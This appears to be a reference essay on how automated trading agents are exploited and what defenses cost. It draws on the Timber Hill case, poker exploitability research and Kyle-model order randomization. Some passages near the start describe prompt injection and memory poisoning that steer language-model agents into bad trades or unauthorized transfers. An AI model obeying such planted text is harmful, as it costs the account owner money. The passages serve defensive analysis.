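# Defenses a trading agent could use to reduce its exploitability

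## How trading agents are exploited and what a defense costs

An automated trading agent is a program that reads market data, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders without a person approving each one. Trading firms ran such programs long before language models existed. Newer agents leave the decision to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and private investors can now connect such an agent to a brokerage account. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic designs, puts the number of agentic trading accounts at the American broker Robinhood at more than 150,000 by September 2026.

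An automated trading agent can lose money by being wrong about prices, but also to an opponent who has worked out how it behaves. Its exploitability is the most an opponent could take from it if he knew its policy (the rule that turns its inputs into orders). Defenses exist against most known methods of exploitation, but they add fees, take time or cause missed trades, and a small account may not earn enough to make up for this.

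### From data to an order

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four parts. Market intelligence collects prices, news and social-media posts. Strategy formulation turns that material into a plan; in a language-model agent, this part is a written prompt plus the model's reasoning. A ledger records cash, positions and past orders. Execution calls the broker's software to place the trade. Some agents run these parts in a fixed sequence, while others let the model choose which tool to call next.

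For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a small agent with 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. For each trading day, the agent receives a stock's opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume traded, some technical indicators, and text from news and social media. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. They limited it to one call because more elaborate designs take minutes per decision, and by then the news has lost much of its trading value.

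A trading agent needs an edge, which is its expected profit per dollar traded, before the costs of trading and running the agent. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. A market maker's edge comes from offering to sell at a slightly higher price than it offers to buy. An arbitrageur buys an asset where it is cheap and sells it where it is more expensive. A language model's most obvious advantage is that it can read, so its edge, if it has one, probably comes from acting on news sooner or more sensibly than others do.

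There is little evidence that news gives a trading agent an edge. Yan and colleagues replayed one month of prices for about 100 large American stocks to an agent with $5,000. The agent returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news, and 5.26% when fabricated items replaced the genuine ones. These are account returns over a single month with no trading fees, so they are weak evidence of edge per dollar traded. The agent also took more risk when it read genuine news. Its volatility more than doubled, and its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, fell from 5.72 to 4.34. Ignoring all news would have made the agent immune to fakes, but its return would have been 3.78 percentage points lower than with genuine news. Reading fabricated news lowered its return by 2.55 points compared with reading none.

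### Four ways to lose to an opponent

Predictable orders cost the brokerage Timber Hill money on the Oslo stock exchange between November 2007 and March 2008. Its robot offered all day to buy and sell certain thinly traded shares, and it moved both its prices after every trade, however few shares had changed hands. Two day traders noticed this independently. The Supreme Court of Norway's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes their method. The trader bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's selling price, and the robot raised its prices. He then kept buying a few shares at a time, which raised the prices further, until the robot was offering to buy at well above what he had paid for the block. Then he sold everything back to it. The cycle usually took a few minutes. Before brokerage fees, one trader made 243,000 kroner this way and the other 156,442. Information Age reported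 that one of them told a Norwegian newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

The court acquitted both men of market manipulation by three votes to two. Justice Webster, for the majority, observed that accepting a flaw of this kind can be a sound business decision because the alternative may cost more. That reasoning holds only if someone is tracking the losses. Justice Tønder, dissenting, pointed out that a person trading so badly would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the robot carried on for months.

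Attackers can manipulate a trading agent through what it reads. Fabricated news consists of false but ordinary-looking reports planted where the agent will find them. Prompt injection is text planted to give a language model new instructions, such as a sentence on a web page telling it to disregard its trading rules and sell. In the benchmark by Wang and Saxena, which covers 15 American stocks, prompt injection changed the agent's decision in 14% of attacks, while fabricated news did so in 62%. The gap makes sense because an agent with a trading rule has some reason to resist a command to abandon it, but following the rule means acting on news such as a chief executive's arrest.

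Each successful fake led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, though its loss depends on how far the price moves before it exits the trade. The attacker can profit by selling the stock short (betting on a fall), posting the fake bad news, and buying back once the agents have sold. The same trick worked on people in 2000, when a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave that release to three current models for their review, all three sold their whole position.

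Visible pending transactions are mainly a problem on blockchains. A transaction sent to Ethereum, the largest blockchain for this kind of trading, first waits in the mempool, the pool of transactions not yet included in a block, where by default anyone can see it. Whoever builds the next block chooses which transactions to include and in what order (University of Illinois, 2025). This makes possible the sandwich attack, in which an attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a paper from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes a version in which the attacker spots a large pending order and offers a higher fee to have his own purchase executed first. His purchase pushes the price up, the victim buys at the higher price, and the attacker sells as the victim's purchase goes through. An agent can correctly predict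 a token's price movement and still lose its advantage to such attacks on every purchase.

An attacker who obtains the key to an agent's wallet, or who can steer its transfer tool, can send himself the money without any trade. Wang and Saxena point to experiments in which researchers planted false entries in the memory of cryptocurrency agents and got them to transfer assets without authorization. A 14% success rate for prompt injection would be ruinous for an agent that can empty its own account, even if it may look tolerable when each success causes one bad trade. The figure can't be applied directly to transfers, however, because the benchmark measured trading decisions. In the seven designs whose code is public, the review found no stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the language model. A limit stated only in the prompt is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

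### A ledger for comparing defenses

One formula is enough to put the losses and the defenses on the same footing:

monthly profit = V(g − c − d − r) − K

- V is the number of dollars the agent trades in a month, purchases and sales together.
- g is its gross edge, measured as if nobody were exploiting it.
- c is the ordinary cost of trading: commissions, exchange fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.
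- d is the cost of its defenses. A fixed monthly fee for a defense goes in here too, divided by V.
- r is what opponents still take from it after the defenses have done their work.
- K is the running cost in dollars: model calls, ordinary data feeds, a server.

The four quantities inside the brackets are amounts per dollar traded, which this reference gives in basis points.

Exploitability is an agent's loss to the best possible opponent, while the remaining loss r is its average loss to actual opponents. Timber Hill's robot was as exploitable the week before the two traders noticed it as the week after, but it lost money to them only in the second week. An owner can measure r from past trades only if attackers have already traded against the agent.

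Theft makes this worse because it is rare and the losses are large. Suppose a $20,000 account has a one in a thousand chance each month of losing everything. The expected loss is $20 a month, or one basis point of trading volume if the agent trades $200,000 a month. But the owner will see no loss in nearly every month, and a year without theft would give him almost no evidence of whether the true chance was one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

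A defense also usually doesn't reduce r to zero. Ethereum users can send transactions through private channels that bypass the public mempool, but *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 3,126 privately sent transactions that lost about $409,000 to sandwich attacks in November and December 2024, or roughly $131 each. *No Place to Hide* (2026) counted 30,607 sandwich attacks on protected Ethereum transactions over three years. Calculating r from either count would require the total value traded through the same channels, including trades that nobody attacked.

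Six defenses address the four losses, and their costs fall on different parts of the formula.

| Loss | Defense | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable orders | Randomizing orders | Varies the size, timing or direction of orders so that opponents cannot infer the next one | Lower g, since some orders are no longer the agent's first choice |
| False information | Cross-checking sources | Requires independent sources to carry a report before the agent trades on it | Higher d for extra feeds; lower V when the check blocks genuine news |
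| False information | Waiting for confirmation | Holds the order back until the claim is confirmed or denied | Lower g, since the price may already have moved |
| Visible pending transactions | Batch auction | Collects orders over an interval and fills them together at one price per asset | Higher d through fees; lower g through delay |
| Visible pending transactions | Private relay | Sends a transaction to block producers without showing it in the public mempool | Higher d through fees; lower g if inclusion takes longer |
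| Seized control of funds | Spending limit | Caps what the agent can move or trade, with enforcement outside its own model | Lower V when a legitimate trade exceeds the cap |

For an agent that trades on news, forgone trades may well cost more than fees, although only the fees appear on a statement. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that checks only content cannot distinguish a fabricated report of an arrest from a genuine one of the same form, so tightening what the agent accepts as news disables the agent. The filter would stop the fakes, but it would also stop the trades the owner set up the agent to make.

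### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A $20,000 account trades $200,000 a month, so one basis point of turnover is worth $20. The gross edge is 10 basis points, ordinary trading costs 5, and running the agent costs $30 a month. Without defenses, the agent loses another 4 basis points to opponents. A package of defenses costing 2 basis points cuts that loss to 1. The last column shows a strict news filter that is free and also cuts the loss to 1 basis point, but it blocks a fifth of the agent's trading, including its most profitable trades, lowering the average edge on the remaining trades to 7 basis points.

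| Dollars per month | Undefended | Defended | Strict news filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded (V) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Gross edge | 200 | 200 | 112 |
| Ordinary trading cost | −100 | −100 | −80 |
| Cost of defenses | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Remaining exploitation | −80 | −20 | −16 |
| Running cost (K) | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Profit | −10 | +10 | −14 |

The paid package turns a loss of $10 into a profit of $10. The free filter blocks most of the exploitation but leaves the owner worse off than having no defense. If the blocked trades had been average, the edge would have stayed at 10 basis points and the filter would have produced a profit of $34. To decide whether to use a filter, an owner therefore needs to know both how many attacks it stops and what the blocked trades would have earned.

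A defense is worth buying if it saves more than it costs, including the cost of forgone trades. The paid package meets this condition because it costs $40 and reduces exploitation losses by $60. The agent is viable only if the money left after trading costs, defenses and exploitation exceeds its running cost, K. Here $40 is left and K is $30, so the agent is viable.

A defense that passes one test may still fail the other. If the running cost rises to $60, the package still improves the result by $20, from a loss of $40 to a loss of $20, but the sensible decision is to switch the agent off. With the running cost back at $30 and a gross edge of 20 basis points, the agent earns $190 a month undefended. A defense that costs 4 basis points and cuts exploitation from 4 to 1 would lower that to $170, so the owner does better to accept the losses from exploitation, as Justice Webster thought a trading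 firm reasonably might.

Account size also matters because K stays the same however small the account is. At the original figures, the undefended agent keeps 1 basis point after exploitation and must trade $300,000 a month to cover its $30, while the defended agent keeps 2 basis points and needs to trade $150,000. But larger orders move prices against the trader and give a sandwich attacker more to take. The defended agent also has very little margin for error. Its $10 profit is half a basis point of its turnover, so an owner who has overestimated the gross edge by one basis point loses $10 a month.

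## What poker programs show about the price of being hard to exploit

Markets rarely show how much profit a trading agent gives up for a given cut in its exploitability, because nobody can compute its best possible opponent, though a computer can do this in small versions of poker. Poker researchers have found that a player can often remove most of its exploitability while giving up a much smaller share of its profit, if it has a fair idea of how its opponent plays.

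### Exploitability as a number

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Write u(s, t) for the first player's average winnings when he uses strategy s and his opponent uses t, and v for what he wins on average when both play perfectly, which is the value of the game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define exploitability as the gap between that value and the worst that can happen to s:

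exploitability of s = v − (lowest u(s, t) over all opposing strategies t)

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. It guarantees the player an average of at least v, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in full, and no strategy can guarantee more.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses matching pennies to illustrate the drawback of being hard to exploit. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the first player picks heads or tails with equal probability, they average zero against any opponent. Randomizing orders applies the same idea to trading. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads wins an average of 20 cents a round, but an opponent who notices can switch to tails and win a dollar a round. Picking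 randomly prevents that loss but earns nothing from the opponent's bias. If the player mixes the two approaches, each dollar of expected profit still exposes them to losing five dollars on average to an opponent who adapts.

Poker often allows a better tradeoff between profiting from weak opponents and being hard to exploit, because players make many separate decisions. Changing some of them can win a lot from a weak opponent while giving a strong one little to exploit.

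### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues developed the restricted Nash response for a player whose model of the opponent is roughly right. In their example, the player has studied an old version of a poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way.

1. Observe the opponent and build a model that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
2. Choose a number p between 0 and 1, which expresses confidence in the model.
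3. Modify the game so that a random draw comes before each hand. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise he may play however he likes. The player never sees the result of the draw.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game. The player's half of it is the restricted Nash response.
5. Repeat with other values of p, and plot profit against the model on one axis and exploitability on the other.

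At p = 0 this gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 the best response to the model. In between, the free opponent does as much damage as he can, so the solution is the strategy that maximizes

p × (winnings against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

When p is 0.75, the player accepts another dollar of exploitability only if doing so wins at least 33 cents more from the modeled opponent. In the matching-pennies example, the player should keep choosing at random unless p is above five sixths.

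The curve is also the best one available, because each computed solution maximizes the expression. A strategy that won more from the model with no more exploitability would have scored higher. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed limiting a player's possible loss to a chosen amount, but according to Johanson and colleagues, that method was practical only for rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted response for poker took less than a day on one processor.

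### What protection cost in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. They measured winnings in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so they computed strategies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6 billion states. They then played the matches in the full game.

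Seven programs served as opponents. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 together had won a 2006 computer poker competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were near-equilibrium programs, while A60 and A80 were failed experiments with large weaknesses. For each opponent, the researchers computed an approximate best response, typically from 5 million observed hands. They also computed a restricted response, setting p so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets. They compared these responses with CFR5, another near-equilibrium program. The last two columns show each strategy's result against whichever of the other programs, including CFR5, it did worst against.

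| Opponent (millibets per hand) | CFR5 wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response, worst other match | Best response, worst other match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | −23 | −231 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | −28 | −97 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | −45 | −701 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | −29 | −557 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | −20 | −89 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | −24 | −109 |
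| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | −11 | −50 |

Protection barely reduced profit against the three S programs. Against PsOpti4, it reduced profit by 52 millibets a hand, from 137 to 85, and against A60 it removed nearly three quarters of the profit. The best response to PsOpti4 lost 231 millibets a hand to A80, which wasn't designed to attack it, so the best response's exploitability was at least 231. Reducing that to about 100 meant giving up at most 0.40 millibets of profit for each millibet of exploitability removed. The same calculation for A60 gives at most 2.64 millibets.

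Those prices assume that the figure of 100 holds in the full game, but the researchers computed it in the simplified one, so it may not. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program for no-limit poker, reports that competition programs built on simplified versions of that game were at least four times as exploitable as folding every hand.

The best responses also did surprisingly badly against opponents they weren't computed for. A60 is exploitable for more than 2,000 millibets a hand, yet it beat every best response computed for a different opponent. Against all eight programs, the best responses averaged between −148 and 3 millibets, the restricted responses between 43 and 78, and CFR5 56. So a player that didn't know its opponent would have done about as well with CFR5, the near-equilibrium strategy, as with a randomly chosen restricted response.

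A rough idea of the opponent was enough, though. Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four restricted responses based on its results during a 1,000-hand match. It won more than CFR5 did against two programs that none of the four responses had been designed for. A player that switched among best responses in the same way did poorly against them.

### Learning the weakness during play

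Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, could measure exploitability exactly because they used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with 288 decision situations. Against an opponent who called far too many bets, a restricted response with p = 0.5, computed from a perfect model of that opponent, earned 46% of the best response's profit with 6% of its exploitability.

The trade-off between profit and exploitability is worse against good opponents. The most exploitable strategy in this comparison was the full best response to the opponent with the mildest faults. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports the same pattern in Leduc with a related method. That method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while staying almost unexploitable, but against near-optimal opponents its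 exploitability sometimes exceeded its profit.

Li and Huang then had their agent learn about each of 24 opponents over 800 hands. The agent computed each strategy's exploitability before adopting it and rejected any above 0.15 chips a hand. By the end it was winning 0.209 chips a hand, compared with 1.169 for a player with perfect knowledge. A rival agent used the same model but played the full best response half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. It won only slightly more, 0.227 chips a hand, and its exploitability reached 2.04.

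The limit also protected the agent from an opponent who pretended to be weak and then attacked. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 without the limit. A trading agent that learns from order flow is vulnerable to the same trick, since anyone can create a pattern with small orders and trade against whoever responds to it.

The agent missed most of that profit because it learned slowly. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations. A trading agent that saw ten relevant trades a day would need 100 trading days, or nearly five months, and the opponent may well have changed its behavior by then.

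### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Li and Huang's limit still allows an expected loss of 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, looked for a stricter guarantee, under which a player can exploit mistakes and still expect at least the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, restate the condition that makes it possible, which is that the opponent must play a gift strategy. A gift strategy is one that is not a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies, so the opponent's mistake costs him money even against someone who is playing safely.

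Matching pennies has no gifts, because every strategy does equally well against a player who chooses at random. A player therefore can't safely exploit an opponent who favors heads. This changes if the opponent has a third choice, handing over a dollar. Once he does, the player can risk that dollar by showing heads for certain in the next round. The player is back at zero if the opponent shows tails, and has two dollars to risk if the opponent shows heads.

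Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running balance of such gifts, starting at zero. In the simplest version, the player switches to a best response only when that response's exploitability is no larger than the balance. After each round, he adds to the balance what his strategy would earn on average against the opponent's observed move, minus the value of the game. Because the calculation uses averages, a win through lucky cards adds nothing. If part of the opponent's plan remains hidden, the player assumes that part was as damaging to him as possible.

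A trader who imitated this by risking only the profits he has already made couldn't tell how much of them came from luck and how much from other people's mistakes, because he doesn't know the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini relax the requirement for a known equilibrium. Their baseline is the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy, so the guarantee is only as good as that strategy.

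### Where a market differs from poker

Poker's forced bets mean that a player who always folds loses money. A trading agent with no open positions can stay out of the market, which reduces its exploitability to zero and leaves it with a loss equal to its running costs. Low exploitability is therefore easy to achieve in a market, but it is worth little without profit. The option not to trade is still useful, because an agent can skip any trade in which it suspects that the other side knows more. An agent that already holds shares has less freedom, because it still risks a fall in their price if it does nothing.

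Fees also mean that a strategy opponents can't exploit can still lose money. Nobody took a cut of the pot in these poker experiments, so an equilibrium player could expect to break even at worst. With a gross edge of zero, the invented account from the previous section would lose $130 a month to fees, even if no opponent took money from it.

The guarantee against loss also holds only with two players. With three or more, the others can leave an equilibrium player worse off, even unintentionally. Jeary and Turrini say that which strategy a player should use is an open question even in very small games of this kind. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted response to many players by giving each opponent a separate model and a probability of following it. On an exchange where traders are anonymous, an agent can't tell which model to apply to which order.

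Computing exploitability also requires a complete list of possible moves and their payoffs, which doesn't exist for a market. A model of only prices and orders leaves out fabricated news and stolen wallet keys, so an agent with zero exploitability in the model could still lose its whole account.

Tests against particular opponents are easier to run, but they don't measure exploitability. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a learned poker agent that came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc. An equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to its opponent's weaknesses, so this result can't show how much an attacker could take. A test on historical prices has the same flaw, because the traders who made those prices can't respond to the agent. Davis (2015) also cites extensive evidence from game-playing programs that exploitability can be a poor guide to results against a variety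 of actual opponents.

### Market makers trained against an adversary

The closest counterpart to the poker work in market making is *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020), which turns a standard mathematical model of market making into a zero-sum game. One program sets buying and selling prices, while an adversary changes market conditions to reduce that program's profit. The market makers trained this way did better on a set of standard measures than two conventionally trained ones, even when tested without an adversary.

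The poker results would suggest that protection lowers an agent's returns in calm conditions. Spooner and Savani's conventional agents likely took too much risk to begin with. If so, the adversary corrected bad training, and the agents gave up nothing to improve. An agent that already had the best available tradeoff between returns and exploitability would have to give up some returns to become harder to exploit. Spooner and Savani compared kinds of training, so their results don't show an owner how much return a particular cut in exploitability would sacrifice.

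The adversaries in this research are also weaker than the best possible opponent. *Robust Market Making* (2025) trains the adversary first, stores it, and then trains the market maker against it for 30,000 episodes. A new adversary trained against the finished market maker might find weaknesses that the stored one missed. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) makes the simulated market more realistic, with orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price. It builds on Spooner and Savani's design, in which the adversary chooses three market parameters at the start of each episode. An adversary that moves only once per episode cannot respond to each new quote, which is how the Oslo day traders beat Timber Hill's robot.

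## Randomizing orders when every trade is disclosed

In matching pennies, choosing at random protects a player but earns him nothing. Randomness can do more for a trader who knows something about a share's value, because it keeps others from inferring that knowledge from his early orders before he has finished trading. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, worked out how such a trader should behave if he must publish each trade after making it. Company insiders often have to do this, and a blockchain trader is in a similar position because anyone can read his completed transactions.

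### Kyle's market

Huddart and colleagues started from a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, an informed trader knows what a share will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, so their combined order is random. A market maker sees only the sum of all orders and sets the price at his best estimate of the share's value given that sum. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) describes the noise traders as camouflage for the informed trader, who profits at their expense. The market maker breaks even on average.

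Suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of $1 around its current price, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. The product of the two, $10,000, is the unit of profit from here on.

The market maker can't tell whether a large purchase is informed, so he raises the price in proportion to the total order, by half a cent for every 100 shares. If the informed trader knows that the share is worth $1 more than its price, buying x shares earns him x(1 − x/20,000) dollars on average. His best order is 10,000 shares, which pushes the price up by 50 cents and earns $5,000. His expected profit across all possible share values is also $5,000, or 0.50 units.

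With a second round of trading and no disclosure, the trader spreads his purchases over both rounds, where orders from new noise traders hide them. Solving Kyle's equations for two equal rounds gives an expected profit of 0.88.

### Two rounds, with the first order published

Now the trader must publish his first order before the second round begins. If he trades as he would in a single round, buying 10,000 shares for every dollar of mispricing, the published order reveals the share's value exactly. The market maker then sets the price at that value, so the trader earns nothing in the second round and his total profit stays at 0.50.

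That arrangement would also fail once the trader saw that the market maker trusted him. A market maker who fully believed the published order would keep his second-round price fixed no matter how much anyone bought. The trader could publish a misleading order and then trade unlimited amounts at the wrong price.

The solution is to add a random number of shares, z, to the first order. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives the result as a special case of a broader model. In the derivation, F is the gap between the share's true value and its opening price, and U is the standard deviation of noise trading. The price rises by λ₁ per share ordered in the first round and by λ₂ in the second. Once the trader has published his first order, the total price rise per share of that order is γ.

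1. The second round is a one-round Kyle market with whatever uncertainty remains. If the price is still wrong by an amount G, the trader earns G²/(4λ₂) on average.
2. A first order of x shares leaves a gap of F − γx after publication. The expected profit over both rounds is therefore x(F − λ₁x) + (F − γx)²/(4λ₂).
3. A trader will choose at random only among orders that are equally profitable. The terms in x and x² must therefore cancel, which requires γ = 2λ₂ and λ₁ = λ₂. An order moves the price twice as far once it is public as it did during trading.
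4. The market maker's price changes must also be correct estimates. A published order can carry twice as much information per share as the anonymous total only if the trader's orders vary as much as the noise traders' do.
5. In the second round, λ₂ equals the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty divided by 2U. Together with γ = 2λ₂, this means that publication removes exactly half the variance in the share's value. Half the variance of the first order must then come from information and half from z.

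The variance of z is therefore half that of noise trading, which matches the value Yan, Yang and colleagues give. In the example, the trader orders 7,071 shares for every dollar of mispricing and adds a random number of shares with a standard deviation of 7,071. The table shows three possible draws of that random number when the share is worth $1 more than its price. Profits are averages over the noise traders' possible orders.

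| Random part (z) | First order | First-round profit | Price change after publication | Second order | Second-round profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,071 | $5,303 | +$0.50 | 7,071 | $1,768 |
| −3,000 | 4,071 | $3,485 | +$0.29 | 10,071 | $3,586 |
| −9,000 | −1,929 (a sale) | −$2,061 | −$0.14 | 16,071 | $9,132 |

Every row adds up to $7,071, or 0.71 units, and the trader always ends up with 14,142 shares. No draw is better than another, so he would lose nothing by leaving out the noise once. But he can't do this regularly, because the market maker reacts mildly to his orders only while expecting them to be partly random.

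Compared with a trader who reveals all his information in the first round, the randomizing trader earns 0.15 units less in that round and 0.35 more in the second. Without the noise, publishing his trades would have cost him 0.38 units, and the noise recovers a little more than half of that.

In a quarter of cases, the first order goes in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table. Huddart and colleagues offer this as a new explanation for why insiders sometimes trade against their own information. They call it dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. The distinction makes sense because, as the table shows, selling first and pushing the price down earns the trader no more than buying honestly would have.

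### When an agent has nothing to hide

The trader in this model gets all his information before the first round, and it stays valuable until the last. An agent that trades on news may not be in that position. If its information will be worthless by tomorrow, it has no later trades to protect and should trade without randomizing.

A trader also has less reason to add noise to his orders when he will receive new information later. Yan, Yang and colleagues model a trader who learns something new before the second round. If 70% of the variance in the share's value comes from what he learns first and 30% from what he learns later, the optimal variance of his added noise falls from 50% to 29% of noise-trading variance. If the later information is at least as important as the first, he adds no noise. An agent that finds an equally good trade every morning therefore has little reason to disguise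 the previous day's trade.

More rounds have the opposite effect. With ten equal rounds and all the information available at the start, noise accounts for 90% of the first order's variance under the formulas, and about 40% of first orders go the wrong way. This is cheap because the model has no commissions. Each order is as large on average as the noise traders' and unrelated to the published orders before it, so the trader's total turnover is his final position multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, which is 1.4 times for two rounds and 3.2 times for ten.

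The invented account from the first section trades $200,000 a month at an ordinary cost of 5 basis points, so 41% more turnover would add $41 a month. The account was losing $80 a month to all opponents combined. Full randomization over two rounds would therefore have to prevent more than half of those losses to break even.

### Opponents who see the order imperfectly

Most traders don't publish their orders, but other firms try to infer them. Yang and Zhu (2020) model this in *Back-Running*, where trades are not publicly disclosed. After the first round, each back-runner privately gets a noisy estimate of how much the informed investors traded. Back-runners know nothing else about the share's value, and they trade in the same direction in the second round.

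Randomizing becomes worthwhile once those estimates are accurate enough, and they can be much less accurate when there are more back-runners. Yang and Zhu give the exact condition for a single informed investor. If noise trading is equal in both rounds, the typical error must be below about 0.18 times noise-trading volatility with one back-runner, or about 1.2 times with ten. In the example, that means an error below about 1,800 shares with one back-runner. With ten, the error could be almost 12,000 shares, which is more than the noise traders' usual order. Yang and Zhu took the number ten from a study of the Swedish market, and they conclude that randomization is likely in practice.

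Their formulas also show how much noise to add and what the investor still earns, here for back-runners who see the first order perfectly.

| Who learns the first order | Best noise variance, as a share of noise-trading variance | Investor's profit, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0.88 |
| One back-runner | 3% | 0.65 |
| Ten back-runners | 38% | 0.68 |
| Everyone | 50% | 0.71 |

The investor is worst off with a single back-runner. With ten, he adds more noise, each back-runner trades more cautiously, and orders move the price less. A single back-runner earns 0.18 units, while ten earn about 0.06 in total. An agent whose orders leak to one firm, such as its broker, may therefore be worse off than one whose orders are public, even if both randomize as well as possible.

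Yang and Zhu also used the model to value retail orders. Trading firms pay many American brokers to send them customers' orders. A firm can then subtract those orders from total volume to see what the institutions did. Yang and Zhu estimate that back-runners' profits equal 5 to 30 basis points of retail trading volume, compared with 70 to 80 for the institutions. These estimates come from calibrating a two-round model that treats retail orders as noise. An agent with a $20,000 brokerage account would usually be part of that noise, so trading firms would use its orders to detect those of institutions.

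### High-frequency traders around institutional orders

Sweden's stock exchange used to reveal at the end of each day which member firms had traded with each other. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, combined those records with private data from four large investors, including the asset manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The data cover the 30 Swedish index stocks from January 2011 to March 2013. Van Kervel and Menkveld grouped 801,341 small trades into 5,136 large orders, which averaged $2.2 million and took a little over four hours.

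While an institution was buying, ten high-frequency trading firms at first sold about $20,000 more than they bought. If the order was still going after about seven hours of trading, they began to buy as well, and their combined position eventually reached about $300,000 in the same direction as the institution. They followed long-running sell orders in the same way.

To check that the firms weren't just reacting to market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period of similar volume, returns and volatility in which none of the four investors traded that stock. In these periods, the firms still took the other side at first but mostly didn't switch. This suggests that when they switched during a real order, they had detected it, or at least the persistent buying it caused.

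When the firms traded one standard deviation more in the institution's direction, the order cost $4,480 more to execute, compared with an average cost of $4,294. The firms' gross profit rose by only $850. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the firms' trading caused the higher cost. The firms followed the best-informed orders, and the price would have moved against those anyway as the information came out. The journal version, *High Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019), reaches the same conclusion about the firms' change of direction.

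Only about 500 of the 3,151 buy orders lasted long enough for the firms to reverse and follow them. An agent that completes its trade in one order gives this kind of back-runner nothing to follow, although it may still repeat a pattern from one day to the next. The data are more than 13 years old, and firms may well detect orders faster now.

Yang and Zhu cite a Canadian study with better evidence of cause. In it, Korajczyk and Murphy found that institutions' trading costs fell after regulators made it more expensive to send electronic messages to exchanges, which reduced high-frequency trading. Yang and Zhu also report the most direct evidence for randomizing, from Sağlam (2018), who found that large orders cost more to execute when the broker split them into trades of regular size, or traded at regular intervals or a steady rate. Regular orders may differ from irregular ones in other ways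 too, so this doesn't show how much a particular trader would save by making orders irregular.

A trader can also be predictable without knowing anything about a share's value. A fund that restores a fixed split between shares and bonds at the end of each month has to sell whichever has done better, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the trade before the first order arrives. Van Kervel and Menkveld describe a model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen in which predators buy alongside a trader who is forced to buy, push the price up, and then sell to him near the end of his buying. The Swedish firms instead began by taking the other side of the trade. But the four investors mostly traded on information, and the predators' method works best against someone who has to trade regardless of the price.

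### Randomizing size, timing and venue

A trading agent can randomize much more cheaply than the trader in Huddart and colleagues' model if it keeps the total size and direction of its trade fixed and varies only how it executes the trade.

An agent that wants 1,000 shares could randomize the size of its orders, buying 60, then 170, then 90, and so on, instead of buying 100 ten times. This costs almost nothing extra if commissions are proportional to value. But a minimum charge per order makes small orders expensive, and orders that are too large move the price. There's no reason to split an order of a few hundred dollars in a heavily traded stock.

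**Timing.** Random intervals make it harder to recognize the next purchase as part of the same order, but the price can move while the agent waits. Yang and Zhu use a daily volatility of 1.9% for a typical American stock. With that volatility, the price typically moves about 130 basis points in either direction over half a trading day. These rises and falls cancel out in the long run, so the delay adds no expected loss. Over 100 such trades, however, its average effect would still typically be 13 basis points, more than the invented account's entire gross edge of 10.

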